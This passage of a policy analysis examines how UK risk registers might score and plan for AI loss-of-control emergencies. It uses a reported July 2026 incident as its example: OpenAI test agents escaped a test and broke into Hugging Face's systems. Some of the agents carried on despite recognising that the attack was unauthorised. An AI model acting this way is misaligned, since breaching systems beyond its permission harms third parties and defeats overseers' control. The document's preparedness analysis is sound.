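A quick response would have made a difference. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But the team would have been switching off the company's own software, and a government could probably have done little except warn other companies. The incident therefore meets the definition of an acute risk if a company's emergency response counts, but only partly meets it if the government has to respond.

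The incident was misalignment, with a period in which nobody was exercising control. It was not clearly a loss of control, because staff could still stop the agents once they knew what was happening. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" that showed "the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", which suggests that the company did not consider it a full example. The Cabinet Office's broader wording of October 2026 would include the incident.

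### Was it serious enough to list?

The incident itself falls well short of the substantial national impact the UK requires. There are no reports of deaths or injuries, and no essential service is known to have failed.

If the incident scored on any dimension, it would most likely be cost. The lowest band starts at millions of pounds, and the total may well have reached that. The independent investigation alone used about $400,000 worth of computing, and OpenAI says its security work after the incident caused "significant cost and delays" to its research. But UK assessors focus mainly on harm within the UK, even when an event happens abroad, and most of these costs fell on American companies. A UK assessor would probably give the incident the lowest impact score, if any.

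That does not settle whether to list the risk, because officials score the worst plausible version of an event. That version can be far worse than the most recent real event, as it is for foot and mouth disease.

The July incident could have been worse. The agents might have got into a company that processes card payments or stores hospital records, and they might have deleted data instead of only copying it. OpenAI expects other developers' models to reach similar abilities soon, including open-source models, which people can download and run themselves. If agents ran on open-source models, there might be no single company that could switch them all off.

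OpenAI was running the models without the safeguards it uses in its public products, which limits how far the results can be extrapolated. In a later test, the company found that the instructions and software surrounding the public version of ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. Some agents in July also refused to take part or objected to particular tactics. A plausible scenario would probably start with another test or someone running a model without safeguards, rather than with an ordinary customer's chatbot.

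Judged on impact alone, a version of such a scenario that disabled payments or hospital systems across the country could reasonably pass the threshold. How likely the scenario is, and whether the UK's method could score it, are separate problems.

### Which entry would it go under?

Among the existing entries, a cyber attack on data infrastructure has the most similar effects. As Infosecurity Magazine describes the scenario, attackers break into one or more UK colocation data centres, which house servers for many companies, and take customer data or operational details. Recovery takes days or weeks, but restoring the information could take years. The Hugging Face breach was smaller and hit a different kind of target, but much of the repair work would be similar.

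The cause fits this entry less well. The entry covers malicious risks, so assessors would look for an attacker who intends harm, and OpenAI's agents did not intend any. But some of them recognised that the attack was probably unauthorised and carried on, so it was not quite an accident either.

The entries for digital resilience failure and national disruption to data infrastructure avoid the problem of intent because the UK classes both as accidents or system failures. But both entries cover services that stop working, whereas the main harm to Hugging Face was that agents got into its systems and took things.

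In some ways the closest match is the UK government's entry for the accidental release of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory. As in the OpenAI case, something escapes accidentally during research, and the people who were studying it know the most about it. The medical response would be useless for AI, but the entry shows that officials treat a failure of containment as a separate risk from a deliberate biological attack. In 2025 they gave it the lowest likelihood score and a "limited" impact, so a risk can have an entry even if it is unlikely and its impact would be fairly modest.

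A new AI scenario would not need to fit its theme perfectly. The 2025 register, for example, lists "malicious drone incident" under accidents and systems failures.

### How the three views compare

The chronic label fits the background to the July incident quite well. The UK had warned a year earlier that AI might outpace the measures meant to keep it safe, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI. Most of the company's remedies, such as better isolation of its tests and changes to how it trains models, are also gradual improvements. But the label does not fit the events of 11 to 13 July, when the urgent tasks were to find out who was attacking Hugging Face and stop them.

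Treating the incident as an ordinary cyber attack would help Hugging Face repair its systems, but it would not prompt anyone to ask which AI company might be running the agents. OpenAI told Hugging Face a week after the attack ended. Similarly, Australia at first left its AI Safety Institute out of its cyber response to the Medicare breach.

Classifying advanced AI as both an acute and a chronic risk fits the evidence best. The chronic entry would still cover jobs, bias and the general growth of AI's abilities, and the cyber and biological entries would still cover misuse. An acute scenario would then be needed only for an AI system that does serious damage without anyone directing it. If the scenario assumed that the developer could not simply switch the system off, it would also cover loss of control.

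The UK government could not have considered the incident in its latest register, which it published on 14 July 2026, the day after the attack ended and two days before Hugging Face disclosed it. Officials could still add a scenario to the classified assessment without waiting for a new edition.

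## Can the registers' methods score an AI system acting outside human control?

UK officials could place an AI system acting outside human control on their risk matrix, but its position would depend heavily on how they classified the event. In the illustrative example below, the same scenario can get a likelihood score of 1, 2 or 3. Scoring is difficult mainly because an AI system acting on its own is neither an attacker nor a faulty machine, and because experts disagree widely about how likely such an event is. Rarity and lack of precedent are lesser obstacles, since the register already includes some rare and unprecedented events.

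Criticism of the UK's method for assessing national risks predates the question of how it handles AI. Since 2021, a House of Lords committee, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Covid-19 Inquiry have all criticised it. The government has changed the method in response, but some of the changes do little to help it assess AI risks.

### Setting aside the highly unlikely

The UK's scenarios leave out highly unlikely variations of a risk, but this probably doesn't exclude loss of control from the start. The UK government does not publish a percentage below which a variation is too unlikely to include. "Highly unlikely" can't mean 5–25% here, as it does on the intelligence profession's yardstick, because that range is the second-highest likelihood score. The lowest score has no minimum probability, and at least eleven entries in the 2025 edition have it, including a large passenger ship accident,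 an explosion at a fuel pipeline and an outbreak of African horse sickness.

The rule removes versions of a risk, so its effect depends on how officials classify AI. If they treat loss of control as one version of a cyber attack, the assessor would probably drop it and write about a criminal gang or a hostile state. If they treat it as a separate risk, it could stay on the list with a score of 1, and the assessor would leave out only its most extreme versions. Treating AI only as an amplifier of other risks therefore makes it easy to omit loss of control without anyone deciding to exclude it.

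The choice of scenario is a judgement. The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) places the reasonable worst case somewhere between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Hilton told the committee, which heard evidence on AI among other dangers, that the influenza scenario reflected what was challenging yet reasonable to plan for, as well as the scale of the possible harm. By that standard, officials might leave out an AI scenario because they don't know how to plan for it, even if it is not especially unlikely.

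### Neither an attacker nor a faulty machine

Two of the three factors behind a malicious score, capability and vulnerability, apply fairly well to AI. Testers can measure what a model can break into, and security specialists can examine how well a hospital or bank defends itself.

The third factor, intent, is the difficult one because nobody intended the attack on Hugging Face. The government does not publish its formula for combining the three factors, but a very low rating for intent would presumably reduce the assessed likelihood.

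Officials could replace intent with tendency, meaning how often a model takes harmful actions that nobody asked for. The AI Security Institute already studies this tendency, along with the capabilities that could help AI evade control. Officials could then score the risk on tendency, capability and vulnerability. But a model may behave differently in tests than elsewhere, so the figure for tendency would be less reliable than it looked.

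The data and modelling method used for non-malicious risks suits equipment whose parts fail more or less independently. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 times, independently, both fail about once in 10,000 times. This calculation is less reliable for an AI agent that keeps looking for a way round obstacles, because whatever gets it past one safeguard may also help with the next. In July the agents were also exchanging messages, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others.

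The split between malicious and non-malicious risks had critics before anyone applied it to AI. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the House of Lords committee that calculating likelihood differently for the two types could lead to "a potentially skewed planning and funding system". He also cautioned against inferring a risk's priority directly from its position on the matrix.

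The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) was more favourable, and listed the "single, consistent methodology" for both kinds of risk as one of the assessment's strengths. The shared scale lets planners compare a flood with a bomb. But officials have to choose a category before they can score a risk, and the published method has no rule for one that fits neither category.

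### No record to count

The Royal Academy of Engineering found that likelihood is especially hard to quantify for events that have never happened and for malicious threats. Floods are easier because they happen often enough to leave a record. Until 2026, assessors had almost no record of AI agents causing harm outside their developers' control.

Assessors can score a risk without a record of past events, as the register's entry on nuclear miscalculation shows. Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 67 published estimates of the likelihood of existential hazards, which threaten humanity as a whole, and concluded that every method had strengths and weaknesses and no single method was best. An assessor could therefore choose among several methods, but could not expect them all to give the same estimate.

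The Academy also suggests studying near misses, alongside horizon scanning, to understand emerging risks. Some near misses involving AI have now occurred, and one way to use them is to break a scenario into steps and estimate each step separately.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test, disrupts an essential service across the UK, and keeps running for days because its developer can't stop it. The figures here are illustrative. After the events of 2026, an assessor might treat at least one escape a year, somewhere in the world, as practically certain. If the chance that an escape disrupts a UK service on this scale is 3% a year, and the chance that the developer then can't stop the agent is 10%, the chance of the whole scenario is 1 × 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.3% a year.

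Recent incidents support the first of these figures, but the other two are guesses. A colleague who thought each guess should be three times as high would get 2.7% a year, nine times the original estimate.

Ranges this wide are common in national risk assessment. The Lords committee reported that uncertainty about likelihood can span at least a factor of ten, particularly where statistics are lacking. It concluded that assessors cannot accurately quantify how likely many risks are, and that the matrix may lead to "a false sense of confidence".

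### A worked example

The next step is to turn a yearly chance into a score. If an event has a constant chance *p* each year, the chance of at least one event in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the 0.3% estimate and a tenfold range around it, over the UK's two assessment periods. All the yearly figures are illustrative.

| Yearly chance | Over two years, if malicious | Score | Over five years, if non-malicious | Score |
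|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0.18% | 1 | 0.45% | 2 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 2 | 1.5% | 3 |
| 0.9% | 1.8% | 3 | 4.4% | 3 |

If the scenario has a 0.3% chance of happening each year, it scores 2 if officials call it malicious and 3 if they don't, even though the AI system, its developer and the danger to the public are the same. Disagreement among experts widens the range to between 1, the score for the passenger ship accident, and 3, the score for a regional power failure.

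The calculation assumes that the annual chance stays constant, which is doubtful for AI. If the annual chance started at 0.3% and doubled every year, the cumulative chance would be about 0.9% over the first two years and 9% over five. The scenario would then score 2 as a malicious risk and 4 as a non-malicious one. Better safeguards might instead lower the chance.

The uncertainty lines on each risk's page could show some of this, but there is no obvious way to mark doubt about the category itself.

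Officials could also publish an AI entry without a score. The 2025 edition kept its entry on malicious drones but removed the entry's matrix. Planners would still get a scenario and a list of things to prepare, which may be more useful than a score they don't trust.

In the Netherlands, the category would not change the likelihood, because the Dutch network looks about five years ahead for both kinds of threat. Swiss officials would have to choose between their two matrices.

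### How far ahead should assessors look?

The use of separate two-year and five-year periods is fairly new. According to the Academy, the 2019 assessment considered risks that could plausibly occur within two years and scored their likelihood over the next year. The 2020 register used the same percentage bands as today's. A danger with a 0.3% chance of occurring each year would have scored 2 in either category, so the difference in the example comes from the change to longer periods.

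There were good reasons to lengthen the two-year period. The Lords committee found that it made officials underrate unlikely and slow-moving risks, and Vallance said that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer". Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning secretariat, had defended the period to the committee, arguing that uncertainty grows as assessors look further ahead, but the committee sided largely with the critics.

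*Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a paper from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies threats to humanity, also recommended a period much longer than two years.

The committee's second worry, about how quickly risks can change, applies particularly well to AI. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, had told it that officials should consider a risk's "velocity", meaning how quickly it can go from unlikely to likely. The committee recommended assessing risks over a five-year period and reassessing them every year, with more frequent reviews of fast-changing risks and an additional 15-year assessment for chronic, unlikely and especially serious ones.

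The government adopted part of this. In its Resilience Framework, the UK Government (2023) said it had redesigned the assessment to look further ahead, include multiple scenarios and use more outside challenge, and had applied the new method in 2022. However, the five-year period applies only to non-malicious risks. The government put chronic risks, including AI, into a separate process, as the Academy had recommended.

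For a sudden AI incident, the switch to rolling reassessments probably matters more than the length of the period, because a five-year estimate made in 2025 would already have needed revision by August 2026. But the switch doesn't currently help with AI, because officials can only reassess acute risks that are on the list.

Some critics think the registers' time horizon is too short. In a 2023 paper, Boyd and Wilson argued that the ranking of risks depends on basic assumptions that national assessments do not always make clear. They used example risks to test how the results change with the time horizon, the choice of scenario, the decision rule and the discount rate, which sets how much less a future harm counts than a present one. They also found that national assessments seldom include global catastrophes. Even under cautious assumptions that counted only harm to people alive at the time,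 such catastrophes seemed far more important than their absence from registers suggests.

No government seems to have answered Boyd and Wilson directly. The UK's change to five years goes a little way towards meeting their point about time horizons, but American law required RAND (2024) to consider 30 years.

### Everything above a thousand deaths

The pandemic scenario, a disaster that killed 10 million people and an accident that killed 1,100 would all score 5, the top band on the UK's scale for deaths. If the scale continued in the same steps, the pandemic scenario would score 9 and the disaster that killed 10 million would score 10.

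This can reverse the order of two risks. Suppose one AI scenario has a 3% chance of killing 2,000 people, and another has a 0.1% chance of killing 2 million. Multiplying chance by deaths gives 60 expected deaths for the first and 2,000 for the second. But both are in the top row of the matrix, and the first looks more serious because it is two columns further right.

Hilton made the general argument to the Lords committee that capped five-point scales understate high-impact risks. The committee agreed that the method was biased against risks that are unlikely but extremely damaging. The government has kept the five-point scales.

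The cap matters less for emergency planning than for setting priorities. Hospitals and councils can read the expected number of deaths in the entry, and they already know from the top score to prepare for something very serious. The cap becomes a problem if ministers use the matrix to divide up money, because an AI scenario with millions of deaths would score no higher than one with 2,000.

An AI incident might also do severe damage of only one kind. Sir John Beddington, another former chief scientific adviser, told the committee that the impact score, an average across several dimensions, was not meaningful. For example, an AI agent that scored 5 for its effect on essential services and 1 on each of the other six dimensions would average about 1.6. The 2026 guide's emphasis on the most severe consequences would resolve Beddington's objection if assessors followed it strictly.

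The seven dimensions also don't measure whether people can undo what has happened. Assessors consider the scope, scale and duration of harm. If nobody could switch off an AI system that had so far done little damage, the scenario might score close to zero, even though the loss of control would be the main reason to worry.

The Lords committee recommended an alternative that would capture this better, from the German risk researcher Ortwin Renn. He describes risks with nine indicators, including how long the damage persists, whether it is reversible and how much time passes between cause and harm. He then sorts the risks into six classes named after figures in Greek mythology. Loss of control would fit his "Pandora's box" class quite well, because that class contains risks of uncertain likelihood and impact whose damage would be wide-ranging, persistent and irreversible.

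The committee says Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland use versions of this system. The UK does not seem to have adopted it, since the 2025 register still groups risks by themes such as terrorism and cyber.

### Who would be responsible for the score?

A department that proposes an AI scenario gives itself more work, because risk owners also have to prepare for their risks. If a risk does not clearly belong to one department, there may be no one to propose it.

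For AI, finding an owner for the risk is probably the easiest obstacle to overcome. The unpublished AI Risk Register identifies an owner for each risk, so someone in government may already be responsible for the risk of loss of control. Since July 2026 the Cabinet Office has also been in charge of AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, which makes it the natural candidate.

The Cabinet Office could share the response to an AI emergency with other departments. The UK Government (2025) said in an update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry that the Cabinet Office now jointly leads preparation for emergencies that affect the whole country's systems, such as a national power cut. Individual departments still handle their own sectors. For example, the Cabinet Office could deal with the AI developer while the health department kept hospitals running.

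But the Cabinet Office also coordinates the national assessment, so it would both score its own risk and oversee the process that checks the score. This would make outside reviewers more important than usual. By mid-2025 the government had set up five expert groups and planned three more. The subjects it named included human welfare, security, behavioural science, essential services and economics, but not AI. Such groups could judge how a week without card payments would affect the country, but they might need help to judge whether a developer could switch off its AI agents.

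### One scenario for many possible events

COVID-19 is the best-known case of a scenario that did not match the event. In separate entries, the 2017 register put deaths from pandemic influenza at 20,000 to 750,000 and deaths from emerging infectious diseases, including new coronaviruses, at up to 100. By the time of a House of Lords (2023) debate on the committee's report, COVID-19 had killed about 211,000 people in the UK, which was within the range for influenza but far above the figure for new coronaviruses.

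Officials could make the same mistake with AI. If their scenario assumed the developer could switch an agent off within an hour, the result would resemble a short computer outage. If it assumed copies of the agent were running in several countries, recovery might take weeks. A small change in one assumption could move the impact score by several points.

Assessing a single scenario can also understate the total danger, as the Academy pointed out. Suppose an AI system could cause a national emergency in ten independent ways, each with a 0.3% chance a year. The chance of at least one happening over five years is about 14%, which scores 4. An assessor who wrote up only one would publish 1.5%, which scores 3, and planners would underestimate the chance of some kind of AI emergency.

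The Royal Academy of Engineering recommended a range of scenarios for each risk. The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register* (2023) reports that the Academy's findings influenced that year's assessment and register. The Covid-19 Inquiry later also criticised the continued reliance on a single scenario. In the Academy's *Academy comments on government response to Covid Inquiry*, a trustee welcomed the government's progress but said that the Inquiry had highlighted "strategic flaws" in the assessment of the country's risks.

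The UK Government promised that a review of the method, starting in late 2025, would consider how to make variations and additional scenarios more prominent. It is unclear whether the review has finished. The public register has changed little in this respect. The 2025 and 2026 editions both appear to have eight additional scenarios.

### Does every risk need a score?

The government's main defence is that the register is meant to be representative rather than complete. On this view, the lack of an AI score matters only if an AI emergency would require something the other entries don't cover.

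Even some of the government's critics support this position. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former minister, told the Lords committee that trying to be comprehensive was unlikely to be productive. The committee thought the classified assessment, which had about 130 risks in 2019, was too long and too focused on being exhaustive. The Hazards Forum, in evidence to the Lords committee on national resilience, also asks for planning that focuses on consequences. It argues that existing frameworks suit a world in which risks were more predictable and easier to separate.

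The defence works well for the damage an AI system might do, much of which would resemble the damage from other emergencies. It works less well for stopping the system, because no other emergency requires officials to find an AI developer and get it to shut down its agents.

The Lords committee proposed organising the assessment around common consequences, with exceptions for a shorter list of risks that either have very severe effects or need specialised planning. Loss of control could qualify on the second ground even if nobody could agree on its likelihood.

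The Academy has proposed a matrix that compares a risk's impact with the country's preparedness, which would not need a likelihood score. Assessors first write several scenarios for a risk and estimate the harm in each. They then examine how ready the country is for the consequences it shares with other risks, such as a loss of power, and for any that are specific to it. Risks with high impact and low preparedness need the most attention.

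If assessors applied this method to AI, they would ask whether officials have a phone number for each major AI company, whether officials could order a data centre to shut down a program, and how long a bank could manage without its usual systems. Assessors could answer these questions with much more confidence than they could estimate the chance of losing control of an AI system.

Under this approach, almost any imaginable catastrophe without a plan would look urgent, so officials would still need some way to exclude the far-fetched ones. The Academy accepts that likelihood is still useful, especially for natural hazards and for emergencies in which the country can't quickly expand its response. By July 2025 it had begun working with the government on a pilot of the approach, but the results do not seem to be public.

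## What changes when a government lists a risk?

In the UK, listing a risk as acute makes a department responsible for planning for it and includes it in checks of national readiness. Listing a risk as chronic, as the UK does with AI, leads mainly to published analysis and guidance. An acute entry does not guarantee good plans. Pandemic influenza was at or near the top of the register for years before 2020, yet the plans for it were little use against COVID-19. Most people who want the UK to prepare for AI emergencies are asking for legal powers over AI companies and a duty to report incidents, neither of which comes with a register entry.

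### From an acute entry to an exercise

Under the Cabinet Office's Resilience Action Plan of July 2025, every risk in the classified assessment has a lead department, which must write plans, test them and monitor its own readiness. Ministers also promised to make departments explain in their annual reports how they manage their risks. The Cabinet Office has written its own operational plans for catastrophic risks, such as a pandemic or a national power cut. According to the UK Government's July 2025 update on the Covid-19 Inquiry, these internal plans include rough thresholds for when the Cabinet Office should take charge.

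The worst-case scenarios also feed into the National Resilience Planning Assumptions, which central government shares with local planners. An assumption might be the number of excess deaths that mortuaries must be ready for. Officials then compare these demands with what the country can do, in an internal exercise called the National Capabilities Assessment. The 2026 assessment covered 23 response capabilities and, for the first time, had a dedicated team to challenge it, according to the Cabinet Office's implementation report of July 2026.

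Local resilience forums start from the national assessment when they write their own risk registers. Since September 2024, central government has also assessed how well the forums could handle evacuations, floods, animal disease, excess deaths, fuel shortages, cyber attacks, telecoms failures and several other problems. It has not assessed their readiness for AI incidents, though preparations for cyber attacks and telecoms failures would help in some of them.

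The last step is to test the response in an exercise. If a reassessment shows that a risk's impact has risen substantially, officials prioritise it in the national exercise programme, which plans one large exercise a year from 2026 to 2030. In autumn 2025, Exercise PEGASUS tested the response to a pandemic over three main days. Government departments, the devolved governments, local forums, businesses and charities took part, and officials used the early findings in a new pandemic strategy. AI has no impact score that could rise, so ministers would have to choose it for an exercise on other grounds.

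None of these steps automatically brings money or legal powers. A department that finds a gap still has to persuade the Treasury to pay for filling it and, if the law is the problem, ask Parliament to change it.

### What a chronic entry leads to

The Cabinet Office's 2025 plan says that chronic risks also need "robust government-led responses". Because these responses are policies, the government can in principle act before an emergency happens.

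The plan's three specific commitments on chronic risks are much weaker. All are promises to produce documents: the *Chronic risks analysis*, guidance on using it, and further guidance for local risk assessments. The government published the analysis in July 2025, with the guidance on using it included. In its implementation report a year later, the Cabinet Office does not mention the local guidance.

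The table compares the steps that follow an acute entry with what the government has announced for AI.

| Step | Acute risk | AI as a chronic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | lead department must plan for it | owners identified in an unpublished AI register |
| Scenario | reasonable worst case | possible futures, with no worst case |
| Planning assumptions | worst case feeds into them | none announced |
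| Capabilities | officials assess readiness | no AI-specific assessment announced |
| Local planning | forums receive the national assessment | guidance promised in 2025 |
| Exercises | national programme | instructions for a voluntary workshop |

Governments can still spend a lot on a chronic risk. The Cabinet Office gives the example of flooding, which climate change is making worse. About 6.3 million properties in England are in areas at risk, and that could rise to 8 million by mid-century. The government has committed £4.2 billion over three years to flood and coastal defences. But flooding also has entries as an acute risk, an agency that manages it and a long history of damage, so listing climate change as a chronic risk probably explains little of the spending.

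For AI, there is even less sign that the listing made a difference. The government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023, two years before it published the chronic entry that cites the institute as a mitigation. Narayan announced the £115 million in September 2026, after that summer's incidents.

The 2026 implementation report has one paragraph on AI. It describes cyber attacks, deepfakes and effects on jobs, and the Cabinet Office writes that it will "continue to explore the challenges" these risks could present. The report's progress tables list dozens of actions, including an index of how well critical infrastructure can withstand cyber attacks, but none is specifically about AI. Biological risks have their own strategy, with 15 outcomes and an annual progress report. All this predates the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack, and the government has since announced more work on AI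 incidents.

### Why the influenza entry was not enough

Pandemic influenza is a good test of what listing a risk changes because it had almost everything a listed risk can get: a high score, a responsible department, a national strategy and exercises.

The Covid-19 Inquiry nevertheless concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was about influenza. The Inquiry found it outdated and hard to adapt, and said the government virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived. The strategy also paid too little attention to prevention, and officials had not learned enough from earlier exercises and outbreaks.

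The register contributed to the first of these problems, since planners had prepared for the scenario it described. It contributed less to the failure to learn from exercises, because listing a risk can help departments decide what to rehearse but cannot make them fix the problems they find.

High scores did not lead to frequent rehearsals either. The Cabinet Office described the 2025 pandemic exercise as the first of its kind in nearly a decade, although a pandemic had been among the highest-rated risks throughout. Much of the recent preparation came only after Covid-19. The government now plans for all five routes by which a disease can spread and has committed more than £1 billion to a network of biosecurity centres. It published its new pandemic strategy in March 2026, six years after the first lockdown and several months later than planned.

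The Future of Humanity Institute (2021), then a research centre at Oxford, warned against "fighting the last war" by preparing only for another pandemic. It proposed eight government units to take day-to-day responsibility for extreme risks. The UK has instead kept its system of lead departments and strengthened the Cabinet Office's role. This is simpler, but a risk that falls between departments can still have no obvious lead.

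### Planning for a national power cut

A national power outage is the most promising example of a listed risk that led to detailed preparation. In the Cabinet Office's 2025 account, the energy department would work with the company that runs the electricity system to restore power, while other departments would handle their own sectors, such as hospitals and schools. The Cabinet Office would send an emergency alert to mobile phones telling people to listen to Radio 2 or Radio 4, then coordinate safety messages with the BBC.

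Officials have clearly considered what people would need in the first few hours, but it is harder to show that they did so because the risk was on the register. The Cabinet Office also cites storm damage in the UK and the 2025 power cut in Spain and Portugal, either of which could have prompted the work even if the risk had not been listed. The evidence supports the modest claim that listing a risk is associated with planning for it and gives a department a reason to continue.

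The example is encouraging for AI in one respect, because the UK planned for a national power cut without first experiencing one. It could similarly learn from AI incidents at foreign companies.

### Who wants the UK to prepare for an AI emergency?

Mohamed's question to Jarvis in February 2026 comes closer than any other main British intervention to requesting an entry on loss of control. Mohamed did not say in it what he expected an entry to change.

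The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, has made more detailed proposals. Gevao, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, summarises its September 2025 report, which argues that the government lacks the powers to intervene in a crisis and relies on "imperfect and fragile" voluntary commitments from AI companies. The centre wants a law that would let ministers:

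- obtain information from AI companies
- direct what the companies do during an emergency
- restrict access to AI models if necessary

The centre also wants companies to report serious incidents, and the government to publish an AI Security Strategy like the one for biological risks. Leading AI companies would take part in regular tests of the country's readiness. The centre expects these changes to make the response faster and more decisive. TIME gives disruption to critical infrastructure and a terrorist attack as examples of the AI-enabled disasters the centre is concerned about, so much of the concern is about misuse. But an order to shut down a model could be just as useful if the model was acting without human direction.

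Gevao's summary does not mention the National Risk Register, but the proposals would provide several things that usually follow when the register lists a risk as acute, including scenarios, exercises and clearer responsibility. They would also add powers that a listing cannot create.

The government paid for a RAND study of loss of control, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). According to the House of Lords Library, the study's main recommendations are that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, that developers have procedures for escalating warnings and ways to contain a system quickly, and that governments protect whistleblowers and consider mandatory reporting.

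The report came out in July 2025, but Narayan still offered no definition when he answered an MP's question about it seven months later. The Cabinet Office's wording of October 2026 is a start, but a usable definition would also have to specify when an incident becomes an emergency. That is fairly obvious for a power cut, but an AI agent copying itself between servers might cause no visible damage for days.

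*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) offers a more specific trigger. Before deploying an advanced system, a company would write a "national security case" for it. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident, and the company would have to notify the government within 24 hours of discovering it. Officials could then coordinate emergency containment.

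The OpenAI incident shows how this idea could help and where it falls short. In late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI staff noticed an agent reaching the internet without permission. If the company had claimed in a case of this kind that its test agents could not do this, it would have had to report the problem within a day. But the proposal requires a case only before deployment, and these agents were part of an internal test. The rule would have to cover testing as well to catch a similar incident reliably.

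Other campaigners focus more on prevention. ControlAI, a non-profit supported by more than 100 parliamentarians, wants a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that could outperform people at all intellectual tasks. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, wants mandatory testing before developers release general-purpose systems. If such measures worked, the government would have fewer emergencies to plan for, though it would still need plans for systems that already exist or that people build illegally.

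### Would one more entry help?

One objection to a separate AI plan is that the UK already has many separate plans. *Are we ready?*, a November 2026 report by the House of Lords National Resilience Committee, criticises most plans for dealing with one emergency at a time, although several could happen together or set each other off. It cites the head of MI5, who said that AI was "supercharging" risks ranging from cyber attacks to biological weapons. If AI amplifies other risks in this way, an AI plan kept apart from the cyber and biological ones might make the problem worse.

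The committee mostly recommends organisational changes. In *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), it calls for a Cabinet minister responsible solely for resilience, a single national strategy and regular stress tests across sectors. According to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Warns UK Is Underprepared for Cyber Attacks*, the Cabinet Office said it would review the recommendations and pointed to existing measures.

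There is also good evidence that general preparation helps in emergencies nobody planned for. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 500,000 people volunteered within 24 hours of the government's call to help the health service. They delivered medicines, drove patients to appointments and phoned isolated people. Such volunteers could be just as useful if an AI agent disabled pharmacy computers.

But the government does not treat general preparation as a substitute for specific plans. In the 2025 plan, the Cabinet Office calls investment in specific risks "integral to our resilience". Under the influenza strategy, planners had concentrated on coping with a pandemic's effects and given too little thought to preventing them. An AI plan based only on common consequences could repeat that mistake. For example, it might prepare hospitals to work without computers but include no way to stop the AI agents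 that had disabled them.

### What an AI emergency would need

Legal authority is probably the largest gap. The Cabinet Office acknowledges that ministers have some powers over heavily regulated sectors, such as energy, but elsewhere have few ways to intervene quickly without a company's consent. The Civil Contingencies Act allows emergency regulations in the most serious cases, but an AI incident might not look that serious until it was too late for them to help much.

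The government is reviewing the act and plans to report in March 2027. The Cabinet Office had already said it would consider whether ministers need more ways to intervene in companies during emergencies. The review could therefore lead to new ministerial powers over AI developers without any change to the register, and so could the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

If ministers used new powers to cut off access to a model, they might also disable hospitals and businesses that depended on it, so they would need to know who used the model before giving the order. A lead department could collect this information in advance.

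British law would also have limited reach. Ministers could enforce an order against a data centre in Slough much more easily than against one in Texas. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has proposed that countries agree on ways to switch off AI systems that escape control, and that cloud companies be legally liable if such systems run on their computers. Adding an entry to the UK's register would not put either measure in place internationally.

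Technical expertise is a smaller gap, because the AI Security Institute already employs people who test advanced models. The government can also convene SAGE, the group of scientists that advises it in emergencies. The difficulty is bringing in the right specialists quickly enough. The agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, so specialists would need to be on call, with permission to see a company's records and some experience of working with its staff.

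An acute entry could help most with this last need, because it would give officials a reason to hold an exercise with AI companies. Participants could work out who calls whom outside working hours, who can shut down which systems, and what happens if a company refuses. They would probably find that ministers lacked some of the powers the scenario required, which would be a strong argument for asking Parliament to grant them.
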